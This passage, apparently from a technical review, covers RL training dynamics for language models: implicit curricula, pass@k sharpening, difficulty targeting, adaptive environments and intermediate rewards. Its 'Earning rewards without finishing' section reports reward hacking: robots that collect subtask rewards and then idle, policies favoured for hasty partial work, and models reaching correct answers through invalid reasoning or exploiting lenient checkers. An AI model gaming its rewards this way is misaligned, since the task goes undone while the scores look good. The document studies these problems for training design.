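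*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) develops a theory of when easier problems help. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training with automatically checked answers.) In the paper's model problem, a small transformer receives a starting state and a list of L operations to apply in order, such as ways of shuffling a pack of cards. The transformer can already carry out any single operation, but it has to learn which one on the list comes next. It earns a reward only if the final state is right.

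Huang and colleagues proved that training on final answers alone can teach a transformer to handle lists up to a length C, which depends on how sharply the transformer already distinguishes the right next state from the others. If training begins with lists longer than 2C, the transformer can only guess, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with the list length L. Supervised training that supplies every intermediate state still works for longer lists.

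The reason is the same p^N that made the silent safe so hard. Let Δ be the probability of choosing the right next state, minus the probability of choosing an unrelated wrong one. It is close to 0 for a model that guesses and close to 1 for one that has mastered the steps. Apart from a small chance of guessing the final state, the reward is about Δ^L, and under certain conditions the slope is proportional to

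Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

The first factor is tiny when the model is unreliable and the list is long. The second factor shrinks as the model approaches perfection, because less is left to improve.

| List length | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.9 | Δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.0095 |
| 15 | 0.000015 | 0.021 | 0.0086 |
| 45 | 0.000000000000014 | 0.00087 | 0.0064 |

(The table uses the same Δ for every length. In the theory, Δ is lower for longer lists, because they contain more operations to confuse.)

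At Δ = 0.5, only the five-step lists have a useful slope. Training on them improves the skill all the lists share, and by the time Δ reaches 0.9, the 15-step lists also have a substantial slope. Those lists then help raise Δ until the 45-step lists can contribute. Huang and colleagues call this progression an implicit curriculum, because it happens even when the trainer mixes all the lengths at random.

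If the next lists are much longer, the model has to become almost perfect on the short ones before the long ones produce a signal. By then, its reward on the short lists is near its maximum and has little slope left, so the model improves very slowly. Its reward on the long lists stays near zero until they become learnable, then rises quickly.

Huang and colleagues proved that both patterns hold when the number of possible states, d, is very large. If each length is at most a fixed multiple R of the previous one, the waits between lengths are shorter than with very large gaps by a factor of at least about d^(C²/(C + R)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this factor is about 215,000 for R = 2 and 10,000 for R = 4 when C = 4 and d = 100. The largest gap therefore mostly determines the training time, much as the largest leap does for staircase functions.

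They tested the prediction on multiplication, where longer numbers need more steps. Each model trained for 1,000 updates and earned a reward only for the exact product. On its own, training with three-digit or four-digit numbers brought Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct above 90% accuracy within 100 updates, but training with five-digit numbers left it at zero throughout. They then mixed different lengths:

| Model | Closely spaced digit lengths | Widely spaced digit lengths |
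|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

When the lengths were closely spaced, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the previous one, and the models made some progress even on the longest. When the lengths were widely spaced, accuracy on the second length improved only after a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

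The smaller model provides the better test because the longest numbers in both of its mixtures have nine digits. It learned more about nine-digit numbers from the closely spaced mixture, even though that mixture had fewer than half as many nine-digit problems as the widely spaced one (one in seven, compared with one in three). For the larger model, the widely spaced mixture also contained much longer numbers, which could account for part of the difference.

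The theory covers problems that differ only in length. It does not explain why REGEX prepared a model for HAS but COMPR did not, since those families were about equally difficult. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may also require rare skills that easier ones never use, but their transformer began with every skill it needed.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new abilities or only "sharpens" existing ones, making the model use them more reliably. Much of the evidence concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that training did not take the models beyond what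 the base models could already do.

Later studies have often found the same pattern. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on the MATH-500 set of maths problems. Its pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, but its pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that training also narrows the range of problems that models can solve when they work as agents. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so.

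A model may have learned to solve new problems even if its pass@256 falls. Chen and colleagues found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it made a larger number of others unsolvable, so the average fell. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a problem with a true pass rate of 0.2% has about a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts.

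Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to GRPO training mostly on problems where it cannot raise pass@256. A problem that the model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on it can only make the model's answers more uniform, which may eliminate rare successes on other problems. When they instead updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, with a reward of −1 for each failure, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also finds that GRPO falls below the base model at 512 attempts, while a method that learns only from failures stays above it. These results show that the decline is avoidable, but they are weaker evidence that the model gains new skills, because discouraging common wrong answers could raise pass@k simply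 by making the attempts more varied.

Some of the evidence for new abilities has a similar weakness. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent whose best score in two attempts was higher than its base model's best in sixteen. Sharpening could produce the same result. If training raised the pass rate on a problem from 3% to 25%, the trained model would have a 44% chance of solving it within two attempts, compared with the base model's 39% chance within sixteen.

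The outcome also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning mostly sharpened a model that had already studied correct solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a model that had not studied them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas ordinary training often did not. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that a fall in pass@k reflects how training redistributes probability between problems, not a fixed limit.

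The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that, in theory, standard training cannot teach a model to produce an answer to which it gives a probability of exactly zero. This limit rules out very little, because language models normally give every possible answer some probability. In practice, learning depends on whether a success turns up during training, which depends on the number of attempts and on what else the model is learning.

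The HAS result is some of the strongest evidence that training can do more than sharpen existing abilities. The base model solved no puzzle in 128 attempts, and the trained model solved them all. But the base model could already describe a pattern as a series of stages, and Huang's transformer could perform every operation before it learned to put them in order. If a solution has 20 steps and training raises the reliability of each from 50% to 99%, the chance of completing the whole solution rises from about one in a million to 82%. Whether this counts as sharpening or a new ability can depend on whether one looks at the steps or the whole solution.

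Tests on new kinds of problem can show how far such an ability extends. Sun and colleagues trained their model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using problems that each involved one complication, such as a moving container or gravity. After training, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two complications, almost none of which it could solve before. It still solved almost none of the problems in which special starting conditions make the ball repeat one path forever. Those problems required a different approach from any in its training.

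## Setting the difficulty of training environments

The Manufactoria puzzles and the star graphs were too hard for the models that first attempted them, and both research teams found workable training problems by trial and error. Designers of training environments usually judge difficulty by the pass rate p, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and often aim for a rate of one half. This target has a sound mathematical basis, but two tasks with the same pass rate can need quite different treatment.

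### Why the target is one half

If a model answers correctly with probability p, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variance equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

GRPO learns from this variation. If k of N answers in a group are right, the squares of their advantages add up to

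k(1 − k/N)² + (N − k)(k/N)² = k(N − k)/N.

When right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the squared deviations from the mean score of 16 answers add up to 4 if eight are right and 0.94 if only one is. If each answer is independently right with probability p, the chance that the 16 include both right and wrong answers is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Chance of a mixed group | Groups needed per mixed group |
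|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.997% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 97.2% | 1.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 27.6% | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |

The peak is broad. At a pass rate of 20% or 80%, the variance is still 64% of its maximum, so a designer gains little by hitting one half exactly. (Some versions of GRPO divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives every mixed group the same total. For them, the pass rate matters mainly through the last two columns.)

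### Restarting attempts partway through

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, moved pass rates towards 50% without changing the problems. Their model made eight attempts at each problem. If one or two succeeded, the model tried again from partway through a successful attempt. If six or seven succeeded, it started from partway through a failed attempt and had to recover. The program replayed the saved actions to rebuild the situation, and trained the model only on what it did afterwards. The program also adjusted the share of the old attempt it replayed by five percentage points whenever the recent pass rate drifted more than three points from 50%.

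The tests used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A 14-billion-parameter model matched ordinary training's best score of 27.4% after 170 steps instead of 300, in about half the time. Its best score was 29.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model came within evaluation noise of ordinary training's best score 1.55 times faster. Each score is an average of eight evaluations of the same trained model, so the scores don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

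In a smaller experiment on mathematics, ordinary training peaked after 211 steps, and training with restarts for both kinds of group peaked after 110. When Zhu and colleagues restarted only the mostly failed groups, training peaked after 186 steps, so much of the gain depended on making easy problems harder. Training that always replayed half of the old attempt peaked after 131 steps, although it produced slightly more mixed groups than the adjustable version. This suggests that balanced groups were more useful than barely mixed ones.

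The average pass rate after a restart was close to 50%, but pass rates varied widely between problems. If every restarted problem had a 50% pass rate, fewer than 1% of groups would have had eight identical results, and 71% would have had between three and five successes. The actual shares were 26.8% and 29.1%. Restarting must have made some problems nearly certain to be solved and left others nearly impossible. The method also discards any group with no successes, because it needs a successful attempt to restart from.

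### Two tasks with the same pass rate

If a model has to complete five stages and passes each one 30% of the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.3^5, or about once in 412 attempts. In another five-stage task, the model might always pass every stage except the fourth, which it passes once in 412 attempts, with no feedback to show when it is close. Both tasks have the same overall pass rate, but counting how many attempts finish each stage distinguishes them.

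| Stage | Attempts out of 10,000 that finish it, five 30% stages | Attempts out of 10,000 that finish it, one hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 24 |
| 5 | 24 | 24 |

On the five-stage task, rewarding each finished stage instead of only the final result would raise the share of groups of 16 that contain different rewards from 3.8% to 99.7%. The model could then improve at each stage, and raising the five pass rates from 30% to 60% would raise the overall pass rate from 0.24% to 7.8%. On the task with the hidden step, the share would stay at 3.8%, because the model always gets the first three rewards but gets the last two only when it finds the hidden step. That task needs something that makes the model more likely to find that step, such as a hint, a worked example or an easier problem that uses the same step.

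The useful measure of a stage's difficulty is its pass rate, the number of attempts that finish it divided by the number that reach it. Late stages are hard to measure this way. If each stage has a 30% pass rate, only about eight attempts in 1,000 reach the fifth, so the estimate of its pass rate would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. A designer who can save states could start 100 attempts at the fifth stage and reduce the error to under 5 points. The saved states should come from the model's own attempts and vary as much as those do, because a model may finish one stage in a state that makes the next harder.

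### Environments that adjust their own difficulty

When a task gets harder just by getting longer, a program can raise the difficulty as the model improves. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 environments that generate problems at any chosen level of difficulty and check the answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers without running code, and higher levels have longer lists. Every environment starts at level 0. When the model gets at least 90% of the answers right at the current top level, the program adds the next level. If the range of levels becomes too wide, it drops the lowest one.

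Zeng and colleagues started with a small model that had already trained on a large problem collection until it stopped improving much. Training in the 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation. Part of the larger gain could come from the new problems. But in a separate comparison with 256 environments, adjustable difficulty beat fixed difficulty, even though the fixed ranges covered every level the adjustable ones had reached.

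Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, had a language model help turn programming problems into 2,739 environments. Their program updates each environment's difficulty d by the rule

new d = d + β × (accuracy − target accuracy),

keeping it between zero and a maximum. The difficulty can therefore fall as well as rise. If d is 2.3, the program draws about seven problems in ten from level 2 and three from level 3.

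The model trains in 64 environments at a time. The program replaces an environment if its difficulty has not risen over the last ten steps, if the model has solved nothing there for five steps in a row, or if it has stayed at the maximum difficulty for five steps. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way averaged 54.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 52.0% when trained on the better of two fixed problem sets. A smaller model averaged 40.2% and 39.1%, respectively. But the larger model did slightly worse on MATH-500 than it did with either fixed set.

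Replacing stalled environments saves computation but may remove an environment that the model could still learn. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has a 67% chance of failing all 40 attempts it makes in five steps. In Manufactoria, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before the model learned the puzzles. SCALER returns retired environments to the pool, so the model may train on them again later. *RLVE* has the opposite limitation, because an environment stays at level 0 if even its easiest problems are beyond the model.

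Some tasks have no obvious setting to adjust, but a language model can rewrite them. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) does this when the pass rate on a task falls below 20% or rises above 80%. The rewriter gets a summary of the steps where the model being trained seemed to go wrong, which the pass rate alone would not show. The new task replaces the old one only if its pass rate moves in the intended direction without overshooting. Rewriting raised the success rate from 55.6% to 60.2% on a text game about household chores, and from 49.6% to 52.1% on computer-use tasks.

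### Training at the edge of competence

Problems with a pass rate of 50% may produce the strongest signal without teaching the model anything it could not already do. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied which problems extend a model's abilities. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained separate copies with reinforcement learning on problems with 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14 or 17 to 20 operations. They counted a test answer as correct only if every step was right.

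On familiar problems, all four kinds of training raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On problems longer than any in the initial training, practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by as much as 42%. These practice problems were just beyond what the model had learned, but it could still solve some of them given many attempts. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too familiar or too hard.

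Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but can solve within many attempts, and retesting as it improves. Such problems may have pass rates far below 50%. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, but only 28% of its groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. A designer who mainly wants more reliable answers can keep pass rates near 50%, but extending the range of problems the model can solve probably means wasting more attempts.

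Reinforcement learning also needed basic skills to build on. In another experiment, problems in two settings used different vocabulary but the same arithmetic. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the initial training, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. When simple problems in that setting made up 1%, the skills transferred even to problems with 20 operations. If a stage fails because the model lacks a basic skill, a few simple examples may therefore help more than any change in difficulty.

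### Starting from part of a solution

A model can't restart from its own success if it has never had one. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used human solutions to problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried giving the model openings of different lengths from the human solution, and chose the shortest that let it succeed at least once. Half of the training set consisted of problems with this opening and an instruction to continue from it, and the other half consisted of the same problems without help. They never trained the model to reproduce the opening itself.

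The trained model solved 10% more of the hard problems within 16 attempts than a model given standard training. On mathematics competitions from 2025, its pass@1 reached 58%, compared with 48% for the original model. Qu and colleagues got no such benefit from mixing in ordinary easier problems, perhaps because most of them trained unrelated skills.

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with an opening helps the model without one, even if the opening contains the step it could not find, because the model often goes back over the opening as it works. It would then be practising reasoning that it can also reach from the beginning. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the opening. With this instruction, the model did better on problems with openings but worse on the same problems without them. A designer who measured only the pass rate with openings would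 therefore have chosen the version that taught the model less.

The length of the opening can set the difficulty. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes openings from successful attempts that a model made earlier, during heavy sampling or previous training, so it does not need human solutions. On hard reasoning problems, this method reached the same training reward twice as fast as imitating those attempts before reinforcement learning, even counting the compute used to collect them, and its final reward was three times as high. Openings from a different family of models also worked.

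### Giving each subtask its own credit

If a model succeeds at one part of a task and fails at another, a single reward for the whole attempt does not show which part to change. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha et al., 2026) describes two attempts at a science experiment in a text game. One fails to gather the materials, while the other gathers them but misreads the results. Both earn a reward of 0.4, so ordinary GRPO gives them the same advantage.

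One method has the model grade each subtask from 1 to 5 and divides the reward in proportion to the grade minus 1, so a subtask graded 1 gets nothing. If one attempt fails at gathering, another fails at interpreting, and each failed subtask is graded 1, the first attempt's 0.4 goes entirely to interpreting and the second's entirely to gathering. The method then compares each share with the group's average for that subtask and concentrates the credit around the turn that decided the outcome.

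The method has to concentrate each subtask's credit on particular words. If the subtasks were equally important and every word got the same credit, their separate advantages would add up to a scaled-down version of the ordinary advantage. The method also cannot help when every attempt gets zero reward, because the grades only divide a reward that already exists. This restriction prevents the model from raising its total reward by grading itself generously.

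The method beat ordinary GRPO by 11.5 percentage points on ScienceWorld, where attempts last up to 30 turns, and by 9.8 points on a game about crossing a frozen lake. On two research and question-answering tasks, the differences were within noise. Terzolo and colleagues traced this pattern to how often an attempt was above average on one subtask and below average on another, which they could measure during training. Splitting the reward helped where this happened often. The method also lets the model reflect on failures and try again, so splitting the reward may not explain the whole gain.

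### Predicting which practice will help

A pass rate of zero doesn't show which easier task to practise first. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) uses a language model to estimate this before training an agent on Craftax. From descriptions of 256 goals, the model estimates how much learning one goal would help with another and which skills the agent should have before it practises each goal directly. During training, a program favours goals on which the agent's success rate is changing and which are predicted to be useful later.

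The table shows success on three target goals after about 1.5 billion steps, averaged over five runs.

| Target | With the predictions | Recent progress only | Target practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Have 64 pieces of wood | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% | 0% |

For the wood target, the agent spent much of its time on smaller amounts before it had ever collected 64. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the predictions sped up learning but did not change the final result much. They also made little difference to the final average over all 256 goals, unless the agent could use behaviour it had learned for other goals as a single action, in which case the average rose from 25.5% to 31.3%. The predictions were therefore most useful when the designer had one distant goal and many possible ways to prepare for it.

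### How many intermediate rewards to give

Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *StructRL*, tested the effect of rewarding many subtasks on 16 simulated kitchen tasks for a robot. A language model divided each task into subtasks that a program could check, such as putting the chicken in the bowl. Each subtask earned a reward once, and only after the steps it depended on were complete. For example, closing a lunchbox earned nothing until the food was inside.

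The reward for each subtask was 0.6/(1 + T/T_d), where T is the time the robot took and T_d is the average time in human demonstrations. If the robot matches that average, the reward is 0.3. Completing the whole task earned 2. The last column below is a rough total based on 0.3 per subtask.

| Average number of rewarded subtasks | Success | Intermediate rewards available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% | 0 |
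| 1 | 45.9% | 0.3 |
| 2.4 | 49.1% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 50.4% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 46.6% | 3.0 |
| 14 | 44.1% | 4.2 |
| 29 | 43.6% | 8.7 |
| 52 | 37.6% | 15.6 |

Rewarding the robot for a single subtask produced more than half of the best improvement. With 52 rewarded subtasks, the robot earned rewards for details such as moving its gripper a little closer to an object, and it did worse than with no intermediate rewards.

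Yin and colleagues tested two explanations. With 14 subtasks, success was 44.1%, 6.3 points below the best setting. Capping the total intermediate reward while keeping the same subtasks raised success to 47.7%, recovering over half of the gap. Then, with five subtasks, they moved nearly all the rewards to slightly earlier points in the same movements, such as before the robot had a firm grasp. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%, so the number of rewards was not the only problem. A designer who adds more rewards should keep their total small and attach them to results that matter for the next step.

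Success also depended on the quality of the subtasks, and was 45.7% instead of 49.1% when a weaker language model chose them. Intermediate rewards did little for unfamiliar combinations of skills. On 16 new long tasks, the trained robot succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the best alternative.

### Earning rewards without finishing

Yin and colleagues found that some robots collected the intermediate rewards and then stood still until time ran out. Each subtask earns a reward only once, which prevents a robot from repeating an action for more, and faster completion earns a larger reward. But neither rule penalises a robot for standing still once it has collected every reward it has learned to get.

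Large intermediate rewards can also make a worse policy earn more reward. In the setting with 14 subtasks, the intermediate rewards total about 4.2. A hasty robot that always completes the subtasks but finishes the whole task only 10% of the time earns 4.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.4 on average. A careful robot that earns 80% of the intermediate rewards and finishes half of the time averages 3.36 + 1 = 4.36. Training would slightly favour the hasty robot, even though it finishes a fifth as often. If the intermediate rewards totalled only 1, the careful robot would average 1.8 and the hasty one 1.2. Potential-based shaping would avoid the conflict in principle, but it needs a suitable potential and the right treatment of final states.

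A model rewarded only for its final answer can earn the reward by reaching the right answer through invalid reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that checking the intermediate steps as well improved pass@1 on longer problems by 4% to 5% and reduced errors in the reasoning. They could check these steps reliably because they had generated each problem from a known set of steps. If a checker only recognised plausible reasoning, the model could exploit that instead.

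A reward can also differ from the result that the designer cares about. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on customer-support tasks and rewarded it for the share of an expert's criteria that it met, but counted a task as passed only if the model met all of them. If a model meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time, its average reward is 90% but it passes only 35% of tasks. At 95%, it passes 60%. In this case, training did raise the pass rate on new tasks, from 25.4% to 36.8%. Tracking the pass rate alongside the reward shows whether only the reward is rising.

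### When the environment names the subgoals

A designer can also make a task easier by listing its subgoals in the instructions. This changes what the environment tests, because finding the subgoals may have been the difficult part.

In one task described by Mehta and colleagues, a customer reports a problem with a monitor. GPT-5.2 searched for general advice about monitors and missed the relevant article. Looking up the customer's order first would have identified the exact product. In another task, the model searched for all of a product's orders in November, received the maximum of ten results, and did not check for more. Telling the model to look up the order or request the next page would probably raise its pass rate, but the tasks would then test only whether it can follow those instructions.

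Hints may still help during training, as the solution openings in *POPE* did. Testing the model without hints then shows whether it has learned to find the steps. Unlike hints, intermediate rewards don't require the designer to mention the subgoals in the instructions. The robot in *StructRL* received only the overall command, so it still had to choose the next step itself.

### How quickly a fixed difficulty goes out of date

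In Mehta and colleagues' comparison, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 30.8% of the customer-support tasks. That pass rate is convenient for training, but a new model can quickly raise it. Suppose the length of the tasks that the newest models complete half the time doubled every four months. After a year, a designer would have to make tasks eight times as long to keep the newest models' pass rate at 50%.

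Environments that generate their own problems can keep up with such growth more easily than a fixed collection can. *RLVE* sets no upper limit on difficulty, while *SCALER* stops increasing it when problems no longer fit in the model's input or take too long to check. Experts wrote the customer-support tasks and their criteria by hand, so keeping them equally difficult for the model means writing new ones.
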